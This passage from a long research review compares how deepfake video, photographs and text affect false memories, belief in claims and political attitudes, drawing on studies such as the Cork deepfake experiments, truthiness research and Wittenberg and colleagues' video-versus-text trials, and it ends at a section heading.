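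The small sample is another reason for caution. If the four versions had equal numbers of participants, about 110 people saw each, and only six or seven of them (6%) formed false memories from text. With groups of that size, the 8-point gap between text and the free video has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 16 points. The 19-point gap between text and the paid-service video has an interval of about 10 to 28 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The conclusion that there was no consistent advantage fits the experiment as a whole, but it understates the result for false memories, where the paid-service video clearly produced more than text did.

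The voting figures are harder to interpret. Murphy and colleagues report falls of "up to 20%", which is lower than both of Hedrih's figures for Harris, perhaps because they calculated the change differently. The control was true stories about Harris, so the falls reflect the effect of the whole accusation rather than what video added to it. Participants also stated their voting intentions straight after a single news item, and the change may not last until an election.

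When the researchers asked participants at the end which stories were false, 76% to 78% picked the invented one. However, 33% also picked a true story, so some correct answers probably came from general suspicion rather than spotting the fake.

### A larger experiment with a different result

The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories*, an Irish news report from August 2024, covers a separate experiment by the Cork group, whose figures are easy to confuse with these. It reports that people formed false memories of a fake interview 23% of the time after watching a deepfake and 22% after reading the text. The experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and its deepfakes showed Harris, McDonald or Martin saying something damaging about housing. The homemade deepfakes did not target Martin.

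With about 1,000 people for each format, the margin of error on the one-point difference would be about 4 points either way, which rules out a gap close to 19 points for these stories. Voting intentions fell more after the written story (13%) than after the deepfake (4%). The news report gives no margins of error, and it ends by inviting readers to take part, so the figures may be interim.

Text produced false memories far more often in this experiment than in the one with homemade deepfakes (22% against 6%), possibly because Irish politicians often talk about housing, so a new interview on the subject sounds familiar. If people readily accept a story in writing, a video adds little, while a surprising scandal may need something that looks like proof. But this doesn't fit the Obama story in Murphy and Flynn's first experiment. More people recognised that story as fake, yet adding a picture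 or a video didn't increase false memories of it.

### One week later

A week after the experiment with homemade deepfakes, Murphy and colleagues invited participants back to check whether the debriefing, which explained the deception, had worked. The 300 people who returned saw the two invented stories, the true story about Martin and a new true story. Between 86% and 92% identified an invented story as fake, depending on whether they had seen it in the first session. The researchers found no lasting effects on beliefs or memories.

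That eases ethical concerns about such experiments, but it is little evidence of how a deepfake affects people when nobody corrects it. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes published up to April 2024, all of which measured effects immediately after exposure. They warn that this could miss a "sleeper effect", in which people forget their reasons for doubting a message sooner than they forget the message. Immediate tests would also miss any advantage that video gains later because people remember pictures better. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that Murphy accepted that deepfakes could be more effective than text if they went viral or stayed memorable for long.

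Only two of the 22 studies, Murphy and Flynn's experiments and the one with film remakes, measured false memories. The evidence on deepfakes, text and memory therefore comes largely from a single research group, and several members of that group also co-wrote the review.

### A new effect or a cheaper one

AI tools seem mostly to make an old effect easier to produce. Long before deepfakes, a misleading question or a doctored photograph could change what people remembered, and AI-edited photographs seem to work in much the same way. After the film experiment, the researchers told Irish Tech News that "we don't need technical advances to distort memory". The 25% rate for the paid-service video is the best evidence against that claim, but the larger Irish experiment found almost no difference between deepfakes and text.

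Fake images and video have become easier to make. To make the balloon photographs in 2002, Wade and colleagues needed a relative's help, a family album and someone who could use Photoshop. Longreads (2026) describes OpenAI's Sora as the first app that let people deepfake themselves, in seconds and for free. But written lies have always been easy to produce, so easier video increases the number of false memories only if it misleads people whom text would not have misled, or reaches people who would not have read the text.

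A test with current generators could find a larger gap between video and text. The clips that the Cork group compared with text all date from before 2025, and the paid service's advantage over the free tools suggests that quality matters.

Automatic editing of personal photographs has no close equivalent in text. Google's Best Take feature, for example, can combine the best parts of several shots into one picture. Someone who sees that picture years later may have no reason to doubt it, because nobody was trying to deceive anyone and the original may be gone. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that viewing edited photographs once raised wrong answers by 12 percentage points. However, their study used strangers' pictures and tested people within minutes, so it didn't measure the effect of edits to people's own albums over years.

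## Photographs that prove nothing but make claims seem true

The doctored and AI-edited pictures in the memory experiments showed things that never happened, but the class photograph in the Slime experiment was genuine. It didn't show the prank, yet it greatly increased false memories. Psychologists have found a similar but smaller effect when people judge claims about the world, which they do in seconds and without an interviewer urging them to remember anything. Participants usually answer true or false, so these experiments measure factual beliefs rather than attitudes or memories.

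### A picture of macadamia nuts

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed 70 students in New Zealand a series of claims, such as the false claim that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. Half the claims came with a photograph that showed their subject, in this case macadamia nuts, but gave no clue to the answer. The students had to answer "true" or "false" quickly, and they answered "true" more often when there was a photograph. The effect was clear for difficult claims, which people get right about half the time, but not for easy ones.

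More "true" answers could mean that the students had become better at recognising true claims, or that they had become readier to accept any claim. To separate the two, Newman and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments. Let H be the share of true claims that a person calls true, and F the share of false claims that the same person calls true. A function, z, converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

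response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

accuracy: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A negative c means the person leans towards answering "true", and a higher d′ means they are better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose someone accepts 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones without photographs, and 66% and 56% with photographs. Their c moves from −0.13 to −0.28, so they lean further towards "true", but their d′ barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.26.

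In a follow-up with eight experiments, Newman, Garry and colleagues found that related photographs shifted bias by about 0.16 towards "true" and had no consistent effect on accuracy (*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*). For claims that people accept about half the time, this shift adds roughly 6 percentage points to the share of "true" answers.

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) cites another common summary, an average effect of 0.23 SD from a small meta-analysis. This figure can look larger than it is beside results from studies that show each person one message, because truthiness experiments average each person's answers over many claims. Averaging removes much of the random variation, which makes the SD smaller. In one experiment, 65 British students rated false claims from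 1 to 9, averaging 5.25 with a related photograph and 5.06 without. The difference is more than a quarter of the SD between students, but it would be only 2.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Evidence, or ease

People might treat any related photograph as weak evidence, since photographs usually record real events. In the first of two tests of this idea in the 2012 experiments, 140 students in New Zealand and Canada saw the names of celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and others judged "This famous person is dead". Photographs of unfamiliar celebrities made students more likely to accept either claim, even though a picture of someone standing at a podium is little evidence that the person is dead.

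The second test gave half of its 54 students descriptions in words instead of photographs. For John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, the description listed a white man with short brown hair, his role as a political leader, and a podium. Such descriptions raised belief about as much as the photographs did. The experiment is one of the few in this line of research to compare pictures and words directly, but with only about 27 students for each format, it could have missed a moderate difference.

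Newman and colleagues suggest that both pictures and words give people material for thinking about the claim. Someone who has never heard of John Key has nothing to go on until a photograph shows a flag and some microphones. Related thoughts then come to mind easily, and the person mistakes that ease for a sign that the claim is true. People may also search the picture for support. One participant, thinking aloud, accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".

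Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, ran a sharper test with claims that compared two things. They asked 1,200 people in the United States to judge predictions about the next three months, such as "Bhang will have increased more in price than aster." People who read a comparison usually think about its subject first (here, bhang) and then compare it with the other item. A photograph of the subject should make the claim easier to process, while a photograph of the other item should interrupt that process. If people treated photographs as evidence, either photograph should raise belief.

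Photographs of unfamiliar subjects raised the share of "true" answers from 52.6% to 61.5% in the first experiment and from 51.0% to 58.0% in the second. Photographs of familiar subjects, such as milk, made almost no difference. For familiar goods, a photograph of the other item lowered the share, from 53.6% to 45.8% and from 52.3% to 47.0%. Zhang and colleagues call this drop a falsiness effect, and it shows that even a relevant picture can make a claim less believable.

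The results favour ease of processing over another explanation, that a photograph makes whatever it shows seem more important and so more likely to rise in price. That explanation would also account for the opposite effects of the two kinds of photograph. But if it were right, the drop should have been larger when the other item was obscure, because a photograph would add more to an obscure item's apparent importance. The drop appeared only for familiar goods. Zhang and colleagues inferred ease from the pattern of answers and did not measure it. When Newman and colleagues timed their participants, answers took about 0.3 seconds longer with a photograph. If photographs make claims easier to think about, the time people spend looking at them hides any gain in speed.

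### A contrast between claims

The eight experiments in the follow-up varied how photographs were mixed within a session. A claim about shoelaces, for example, might appear with an unrelated photograph of a pig. The table shows how much bias towards "true" shifted compared with no photograph, with 95% confidence intervals, in the seven experiments that used true-or-false answers.

| What each person saw | Related photograph | Unrelated photograph |
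|---|---|---|
| Some claims with related photographs, some with unrelated ones, some with none (628 people) | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
| Half the claims with photographs, either all related or all unrelated (381 people) | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| Every claim in the same format (602 people) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |

When each person saw only one format, the truthiness effect disappeared. The confidence interval allows a rise of at most about 3 percentage points. Newman and colleagues argue that this happens because people notice how easy a claim is to process only when that ease differs from what they expect. A claim with a photograph feels easy next to a claim without one, but no claim stands out when they all have photographs. Another possibility is that the changing format draws attention to the photographs, and that people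 who always see the same format rely on other cues, such as how familiar a name sounds.

Because of this limit, an experiment that shows each participant one post in one format would probably miss the effect, even if photographs do influence people who scroll through a mixture of posts. A picture may also add little in a feed where nearly every post has one, which resembles the last row of the table.

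Nadarevic and colleagues report that Cardwell and colleagues found the effect for positive claims but not for negative ones. If that holds generally, a stock portrait of the Harwick mayor would add more credibility to a story that she had won an award than to a story that she had taken a bribe. The results for dead celebrities suggest that there are exceptions. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues added photographs to an experiment on misleading information. The misleading information had a robust effect, but the photographs did not increase "true" answers.

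In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), Fenn and colleagues used claims such as "The Mona Lisa has no eyebrows", half of them with photographs. The photographs' effect lasted up to two days, according to The Jury Expert's *The truthiness of visual evidence* (2013). The feeling of ease need not last that long, because people may remember deciding that a claim was true.

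### Headlines and simulated feeds

Trivia about nuts has low stakes, and most people have no opinion on it, but photographs also raised belief in two sets of experiments with more realistic material. *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines* (Smelter and Calvillo, 2020) reports four experiments with 659 people in total. Pictures made headlines seem more accurate, by a similar amount for true and false ones. Making the headlines visually clearer did not have the predicted effect, which suggests the pictures helped people think about the content rather than read the words.

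Fenn, Ramsay and colleagues showed people true and false general-knowledge statements in a simulated social media feed. When a related photograph accompanied the statements, people believed them more, liked them more and were more willing to share them, according to the abstract in SARMAC's *JARMAC Editor's Choice* (2019), a selection by a society for applied memory research. People may have been more willing to share the statements because they believed them more, but they may also prefer to share posts that look better.

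Nadarevic and colleagues found no such effect. In three experiments, they varied whether a statement came with a picture, whether participants had already seen it, and who had supposedly said it. The third experiment used headlines in the style of Facebook posts, with the names and logos of real or invented news outlets. The table shows how much each feature raised truth ratings on a 1-to-6 scale.

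| Experiment | Picture rather than none | Repeated rather than new | More credible source rather than less credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, 87 students in Norway | 0.02 | Not tested | 0.63 |
| Statements, 91 students in Norway | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Headlines, 64 people in Germany | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Every participant saw statements with and without pictures, so the lack of a contrast can't explain the result. Pictures made no more difference to statements without a source, so the sources weren't simply masking their effect. Participants may have needed less help picturing these subjects, which included health, education and politics, than picturing bhang. Nadarevic and colleagues had also chosen their sample sizes to detect moderate effects. In the experiment with headlines, the 95% confidence interval for pictures runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.14, which would allow a rise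 of nearly 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about what the British students showed. The experiments are compatible with a small truthiness effect, but they suggest that a credible source or a second exposure matters far more.

Pictures may also mislead people by getting more of them to read a claim, an effect that laboratory experiments can miss. In their review *Misinformed by images*, Newman and Schwarz (2024) point out that experimenters ask everyone to read the claim, whether or not it has a picture. Online, many people scroll past a plain claim and stop at an illustrated one. Suppose that 200 residents of Harwick would read a false headline without a picture, 300 would read it with one, and a tenth of readers would believe it either way. The picture would raise the number of people misled from 20 to 30, but a standard experiment would find no effect because the picture doesn't make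 the headline more convincing to those who read it.

### Brain scans and charts

An earlier finding about pictures looked just as solid but mostly did not hold up. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that brain images made scientific claims more credible. In an experiment described in Lumen Learning's teaching text *The Replication Crisis*, 156 students each read three articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. The students rated the articles with brain images as making more scientific sense. In their 2012 paper on truthiness, Newman and colleagues cited the result as a "particularly worrisome example" of how much people trust pictures.

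In 2013, Michael and colleagues repeated the test in ten experiments and found almost no effect. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several other studies that failed to reproduce the original findings. *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias* describes the evidence as mixed, with support from well-known early studies and null results from more recent ones.

Effects often shrink in this way because small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when chance exaggerates the result, and significant results are easier to publish. The shrinkage doesn't show that all uninformative pictures are harmless. Readers who see a brain scan beside a full article also have the article's arguments to consider, while readers who see a photograph beside a one-line claim have almost nothing else to go on.

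Researchers have had a similar dispute over charts. *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) found that adding a trivial graph or formula to information about a drug increased belief that the drug worked. Tal and Wansink thought this was because people associate graphs with science.

Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, failed to replicate the result in four attempts on two crowdsourcing platforms. They also tested whether a chart helped people judge how well the drug worked. The data suggested that it improved understanding, according to Aviz's page of study materials of the same name (2017). A chart of a drug's effect gives information, so a reader who becomes more confident after seeing it may have learned something. Researchers who want to show that a picture misleads people need to check that it adds no information, or at least measure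 accuracy as well as belief, as Newman and colleagues did.

*Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words* (Whitehead, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments in which decorative pictures made corrections of common science misconceptions neither more nor less effective. One correction explained that encephalitis is an inflammation of the brain, not the liver, and could appear with a picture of either organ, sometimes marked with a green tick or a red cross. The corrections worked well with or without pictures, whether participants answered immediately or up to two weeks later. Participants who had just read the right answer had little reason to rely on a feeling of ease.

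The truthiness effect has replicated better than the brain-image effect. Several experiments with 200 or more participants have reproduced it, and Smelter and Calvillo found it with different material. But Newman took part in much of the research that supports it, and a separate group, Nadarevic and colleagues, reported null results. There is good evidence for a small effect on quick judgments about unfamiliar subjects, but much weaker evidence for an effect on familiar subjects or on claims that come with arguments or a clear source.

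### Illustrations made to order

Newman and Schwarz classify images by how they relate to the claim beside them. In Whitehead and colleagues' summary of the categories, an image may provide real evidence, give a slanted view of an event, come from a different event, be fake, or merely decorate the text. Concern about AI image generators has focused on fakes, but generators can also produce decorative images for any sentence. Even an accurate generated picture of macadamia nuts will make a false claim about their ancestry slightly more believable if it has the same effect as a photograph.

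Writers have long used stock photographs to decorate claims. An image generator adds most when no suitable photograph exists, and such subjects are often the unfamiliar ones for which truthiness is strongest. A writer who invents a rare tropical fungus and a false claim about its medical uses can now illustrate the claim in seconds. Experiments would have to show whether generated pictures of unfamiliar things raise belief as much as photographs do. Since written descriptions worked about as well as photographs in 2012, the pictures probably don't need to be photorealistic, and a text generator could have some of the same effect by adding a few irrelevant details.

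Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, took 20 images that people had made with Midjourney, an AI image generator, and wrote a false headline to match each one. They also used 20 real photographs with true headlines. The 212 participants, all living in the United States, rated from 0 to 10 how realistic each image was and how much evidence it gave for its headline, and later how much they believed the headline.

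False headlines were more believable when their images seemed realistic or seemed to provide strong evidence. Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 points more. Participants always saw the images when rating belief, so the experiment doesn't show how much the images added. The realism ratings may also partly reflect the events themselves, because an absurd event can make both the picture look unreal and the headline sound false. The images depicted what the headlines claimed, so they were closer to fake evidence than to decoration.

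Another result from Guo and colleagues may also apply to decorative images. A separate group of 150 people judged the same headlines without rating the images first. They believed the false headlines more than the group that had rated the images (4.41 against 4.14), and believed the true ones about equally. Examining the images may therefore have reduced belief in the false headlines, although the difference is small and comes from comparing two separate experiments. The result fits other research on processing fluency, in which people who noticed why something felt easy tended to discount the feeling.

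Labels that say an image is AI-generated may not help. They are usually meant to stop people from mistaking a generated scene for a real one, and a reader of the macadamia claim has made no such mistake. A label would help only if it led the reader to notice that the picture has no bearing on the claim. Filters that block deceptive images wouldn't catch the picture either, because it is misleading only in combination with the caption, which someone may write after the image is generated.

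## The same message shown as video, as images or as text

The truthiness experiments added pictures to written claims. Since the 1930s, other researchers have compared spoken or filmed messages with written versions, mostly by measuring attitudes. Reviewers long held that live speeches persuade better than recorded ones, and recorded ones better than print. In *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, Chaiken (1975) re-examined the experiments behind that ranking and found weaker evidence than the reviews implied. In one 1934 experiment, students' attitudes towards war, birth control and other topics shifted most after a live speech and least after a printed one, but none of the average shifts was statistically reliable.

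### Hard messages and likeable speakers

Chaiken divided persuasion into two steps, taking in a message and then accepting it. Text should make a message easier to take in, because readers can slow down or go back. Video should help people accept it, because a face and a voice convey more than the words alone. If so, which format persuades better depends on how hard the message is to follow.

To test this, Chaiken gave 252 students some background on a labour dispute over an unpaid Christmas bonus, then a law student's argument for the company on videotape, on audiotape or as a transcript. The argument had an easy and a hard version with the same content. The hard version used longer sentences, averaging about 30 words instead of 20, and harder wording, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". The table shows how far the students' opinions moved towards the company on a 15-point scale,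 compared with 47 students who read only the background.

| Modality | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Audio | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Text | 2.9 | 4.7 |

Video scored 1.8 points higher than text with the easy version and 1.7 points lower with the hard one. Those gaps equal about 13 and 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale, which is large for this field. The averages across both versions were nearly equal, at 3.9 for video and 3.8 for text. A researcher who had used only one version would have reported a clear advantage for one format.

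Readers also remembered more of the three arguments than viewers did (an average of 2.4, compared with 1.9). Students found the hard version on tape both difficult and unpleasant. Students who remembered fewer arguments or found the message more unpleasant tended to change their opinions less. Readers understood the hard and easy versions about equally well, so the theory doesn't explain why the hard transcript persuaded them more. They showed a weak tendency to see the writer of the hard version as more of an expert, which may be part of the reason.

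Readers had seven minutes for about 955 words, which was enough time to reread the difficult sentences. Someone reading the same text on a phone may stop after the first paragraph, so the advantage of text for difficult messages probably depends on the reader's patience.

Stiff and Mongeau's textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016) describes the same pattern in a 1976 experiment by Chaiken and Eagly. In 1983, Chaiken and Eagly varied the speaker's likeability instead of the message's difficulty. A likeable speaker persuaded people more on video than in writing, while an unlikeable one persuaded them more in writing. The usual explanation is that video draws attention to the speaker, so the speaker's qualities matter more. By this logic, a popular mayor of Harwick should deny the bribe on camera, and an unpopular one should issue a written statement. Stiff and Mongeau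 conclude that no medium is more persuasive overall.

### Seventy-two clips and their transcripts

If the better modality depends on the message and the speaker, an experiment needs many messages to measure the average difference. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, used 72 clips in two experiments with 7,609 Americans. In the first experiment, 4,266 people each received up to four messages drawn from 48 professional political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage. In the second, 3,343 people each received up to three drawn from 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19, ranging from Donald Trump discussing testing rates to a demonstration of handwashing.

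For each message, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the clip, read an annotated transcript or receive nothing. The transcript gave every spoken word and described the important visual details, so it was matched text in the strict sense. One clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college. After watching or reading it, participants rated how strongly they believed that Sanders "actually said" this (believability) and how far they agreed that tuition should be free (attitude). Participants who received nothing answered only the questions that made sense without the message.

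The table gives the results in SD units, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video against text | Believability | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Video against text | Attitude | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Video against text | Willingness to share | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |
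| Video against text | Interest in learning more | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Text against no message | Attitude | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |

Video had a clear advantage on believability and a much smaller one on attitudes and sharing. Across individual clips, video's largest advantage on attitudes was smaller than its smallest advantage on believability. Age, party and political knowledge made little difference.

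This consistency probably doesn't contradict Chaiken's results, in which the outcome reversed depending on how difficult the message was. Advertisements and popular YouTube clips are short and made for a general audience, so nearly all of them probably resemble her easy version, for which video also did better. The 72 clips provide little evidence about detailed legal or economic arguments. Wittenberg and colleagues' statistical model also pulls the estimates for individual clips slightly towards the average, so the clips' actual effects may differ more than the estimates do.

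The gap between believability and attitude is not very surprising, because someone can believe that Sanders called for free tuition without agreeing with him. Belief and attitude are much more closely connected in a scandal, because anyone who believes that a mayor took a bribe has a reason to think less of her. All 72 clips were authentic, and most argued for a position or gave advice, so the small effect on attitudes may not carry over to invented scandals, which other researchers have tested separately.

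*Soundtracking Policy* (2026) tested background music in social media videos about homelessness and immigration arrests. Music strengthened viewers' emotions and made the videos seem more credible, depending on the issue, but it did not change support for any policy.

### Small in points, large as a multiple

Wittenberg and colleagues call video's persuasive advantage minimal, and in absolute terms it is small, at 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 30. But text did not move attitudes far either. The size of video's effect relative to that of text is:

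multiple = (effect of text + advantage of video) ÷ effect of text

For the political advertisements, this ratio is (0.07 + 0.08) ÷ 0.07, or about 2.1. For the Covid-19 clips, it is (0.14 + 0.11) ÷ 0.14, or about 1.8. The same data therefore support both the claim that video barely matters and that it roughly doubles a message's effect.

Suppose that Harwick holds a vote on the developer's housing scheme, that 45% of residents support it, and that opinions follow a bell curve. If every resident read a message as effective as the transcripts of the political advertisements, support would rise to about 47.8%. If everyone watched the video instead, support would rise to about 51.0%, and the scheme would pass. If support started at 40%, the video would raise it to about 46%, and the scheme would fail with either format. The absolute difference between video and text, about 3 percentage points,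 would change the result only in a close vote. This calculation generously assumes that everyone sees the message and that its effect lasts until the vote.

The ratio of video's effect to text's matters more to someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget. If video has twice the effect of text, showing the clip to 5,000 people changes opinion as much in total as showing the transcript to 10,000. Video used to be the better buy in that case only if producing and distributing it cost less than twice as much per person as text. Now that a generated clip costs a couple of dollars, production adds almost nothing to the total cost, so even a small advantage per viewer may be worth having.

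However, the multiple is far less certain than the absolute gap. At the extremes of the intervals for the political advertisements, it could be as low as 1.5 or almost as high as 4. The same readers also enter both parts of the calculation, so if the people who read the transcripts happened to be a little less receptive than the others, text would look weak and video's advantage would look large. A multiple can also make a trivial difference sound impressive. For example, a video that moves attitudes by 0.02 SD is twice as effective as a text that moves them by 0.01 SD.

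The absolute gap is better than the multiple for predicting how far a video will shift opinion, and it was between 0.05 and 0.16 SD in both experiments. The multiple is useful for comparing two versions of a message that will reach the same people, provided that someone would really publish the text version.

### Dull transcripts and busy feeds

Wittenberg and colleagues doubt that their text version meets that condition. It was a transcript with descriptions of the camera shots, whereas a campaigner would write an article or an opinion piece. If an article is more compelling than a transcript, the experiments exaggerate the gap between video and text. Suppose an article on the same subject moved attitudes by 0.11 SD instead of the transcript's 0.07. Video's lead would shrink from 0.08 SD to 0.04, and its effect would be 1.4 times that of text instead of 2.1 times.

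Because the transcripts contained the same information as the clips, any remaining difference in persuasion must come from something else, such as tone of voice or the emotion in a face. Wittenberg and colleagues attribute as much as half of video's persuasive effect to such features, though they could not tell which ones mattered. Using an article instead of a transcript would be more realistic, but if the article persuaded better than the clip, it would be unclear whether the modality or the extra arguments were responsible.

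The experiments may understate video's advantage outside a survey, where messages compete for attention. Before the first experiment, participants had to pass checks that they could watch and hear a video, and only 4,629 of the 7,982 people who had agreed to take part passed. The survey then put each message directly in front of them, so it could not show whether video, like an illustrated headline, makes more people stop scrolling. Ben Tappin, one of the researchers, points out in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that even a small advantage could add up quickly if video reaches many more people.

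Wittenberg's 2023 dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, which includes this work, examined whether video reaches more people than text. On Facebook, political videos tended to attract more interest than text-based news articles. But when participants in an experiment could choose what to read, watch or share, they did not consistently prefer video. Facebook's ranking of posts could explain part of the difference, and so could the videos and articles covering different things.

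The dissertation's eight experiments involved more than 20,000 adults and more than 150 messages. Wittenberg again found that video had a substantial advantage over text on believability and a marginal one on attitudes. In a two-wave study, both video and text still had visible effects on opinions several days later. That counts against a strong form of the theory about memory for pictures, in which text's effect fades quickly while video's lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a more recent paper on chatbots, still describes video's persuasive advantage over text as small.

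### False stories on WhatsApp

S. Shyam Sundar, who described the realism heuristic, and two colleagues got a more alarming result with false news. For *Seeing Is Believing*, interviewers used a phone to show each of 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna a WhatsApp message containing one of three false stories, as text, audio or video. One was about factories making rice out of plastic, and another was about a supposed terrorist posing as a clothes seller. The third was a cheapfake that used slowed-down sound to make the politician Arvind Kejriwal seem drunk.

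On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the stories' credibility at 4.58 as video, 3.94 as audio and 3.87 as text. When the interviewers asked whether the story was real, 58% of viewers said it was, compared with 48% of listeners and 33% of readers. Viewers were also more willing than readers to share the stories with their families (4.37 compared with 3.58). The differences for sharing with friends and with other people were similar but narrowly missed statistical significance, and a joint test of all three kinds of sharing found no significant effect.

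The results differ from those of Wittenberg and colleagues partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Sundar and colleagues measured credibility, which is close to believability, and did not ask about attitudes. Their participants rated video about 0.43 SD more credible than text. Because there were only 60 people per modality, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.7 SD, and it includes the 0.26 and 0.28 SD that Wittenberg and colleagues found for believability. Both studies found that people more readily believe what they see on video, but the Indian study is too small to show that the effect is larger for false stories.

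The results for sharing look further apart, at about 0.36 SD for sharing with family in India and 0.08 SD in the United States, though the Indian estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero. The difference may still be real, because many of the Indian participants said they would share the story to warn others, which makes sense only if the story seems true. An American advertisement about the minimum wage gives people less reason to warn others.

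The choice of stories also favoured video. Sundar and colleagues picked hoaxes that already existed as videos and then turned them into text and audio. The story about rice showed a man feeding plastic sheets into a machine and grains coming out. The footage looked like proof, which a written account could not provide. A hoax built around a forged letter or an invented statistic might be as convincing in writing. Wittenberg and colleagues also started with videos and derived the text from them, so neither study tested the effect of turning a good article into a video.

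*Seeing Is Believing* also reports that people who cared little about a story's subject found it more credible as video, while those who cared a lot found it more credible as text or audio. This fits the idea that people rely on the realism heuristic when they aren't paying much attention. Perceived realism partly explained video's advantage among participants who cared little about the subject, but not in the sample as a whole. The evidence is tentative because people who rated a subject as important also tended to rate the story as credible (a correlation of 0.75), which makes it hard to separate the two.

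Rural and urban participants responded similarly to video, although the researchers had expected a stronger effect in rural areas, where many of the lynchings linked to WhatsApp rumours took place. Credibility varied more with the story than with the format.

### Generated video

All of these experiments used filmed material. Their results apply to AI-generated video only if viewers respond to it in the same way. Viewers found the 2023 virus lecture less credible when both the face and the voice were synthetic, but a newer study found no such loss. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (a Utah Valley University report, June 2026), Amacher, Banner and colleagues compared filmed advocacy videos with AI-generated versions that students made with publicly available tools.

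In one study, 632 participants said how they would vote on an invented federal housing measure, watched one of four videos and then answered again. Each video argued for or against the measure and was either filmed or AI-made. Opinions changed by similar amounts after the filmed and AI-made videos, and viewers rated the AI-made speakers as just as trustworthy, knowledgeable and persuasive as the filmed ones. Only 16.4% of those who saw an AI-made video identified it as one.

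Amacher and colleagues conclude that deepfakes influenced opinions "just as effectively as real media", but the design supports a weaker claim. They averaged the size of each person's change in opinion and ignored its direction, so a viewer who turned against the measure after a video in its favour counted as much as one whom the video won over. People also give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and this average would count those differences as influence. The study had no group that saw no video, so both kinds of video could have produced the same average change without persuading anyone.

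The sample was also too small to show that the two kinds are equivalent. With about 316 people for each kind and 80% power, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more, which is two to three times the gap between video and text in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. The ratings of the speakers are more informative because they suggest that a generated presenter no longer has an obvious credibility problem. But Amacher and colleagues had no text version, so their results don't show whether either kind of video is more persuasive than a written argument.

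*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preprint on research methods in international relations, compared generated video with text. Researchers in that field often give people a vignette, a short written scenario about a foreign crisis, and ask which policies they would support. An AI-generated video could make the scenario feel more real. The preregistered experiment compared the video with a long text with AI-generated images, a long text without images, and a short vignette.

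The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest shifts in policy preferences. All three long versions outperformed the short vignette on every measure except attentiveness. If the researchers had compared only the video with the vignette, they would have found a benefit and probably attributed it to the video format, even though the long text did about as well.

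A long vignette is written to be read, unlike the transcripts in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. The result therefore fits their suspicion that dull transcripts had exaggerated video's advantage. Participants might also have noticed flaws in the generated video, or found the scenario easier to absorb by reading at their own pace.

But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. If each participant sees one version, an experiment needs about 2,450 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.08 SD. If generated video had the same modest advantage over text as the political advertisements did, a smaller experiment could miss it. A large advantage would be much harder to miss, and *Let’s Get Reel* found no sign of one.

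*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) found that neither AI-generated images nor decontextualised footage consistently outperformed false text. In *Let's Get Reel*, a long text illustrated with images did slightly better than video, perhaps because the text already contained the whole scenario.

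## Fabricated events: fake video compared with fake text

Wittenberg and colleagues used authentic clips. Several other experiments have compared fake political images or videos with text making the same false claim. Most found little or no advantage for the visual version, but one of the larger experiments found that only the videos did harm.

### Elizabeth Warren in a kitchen

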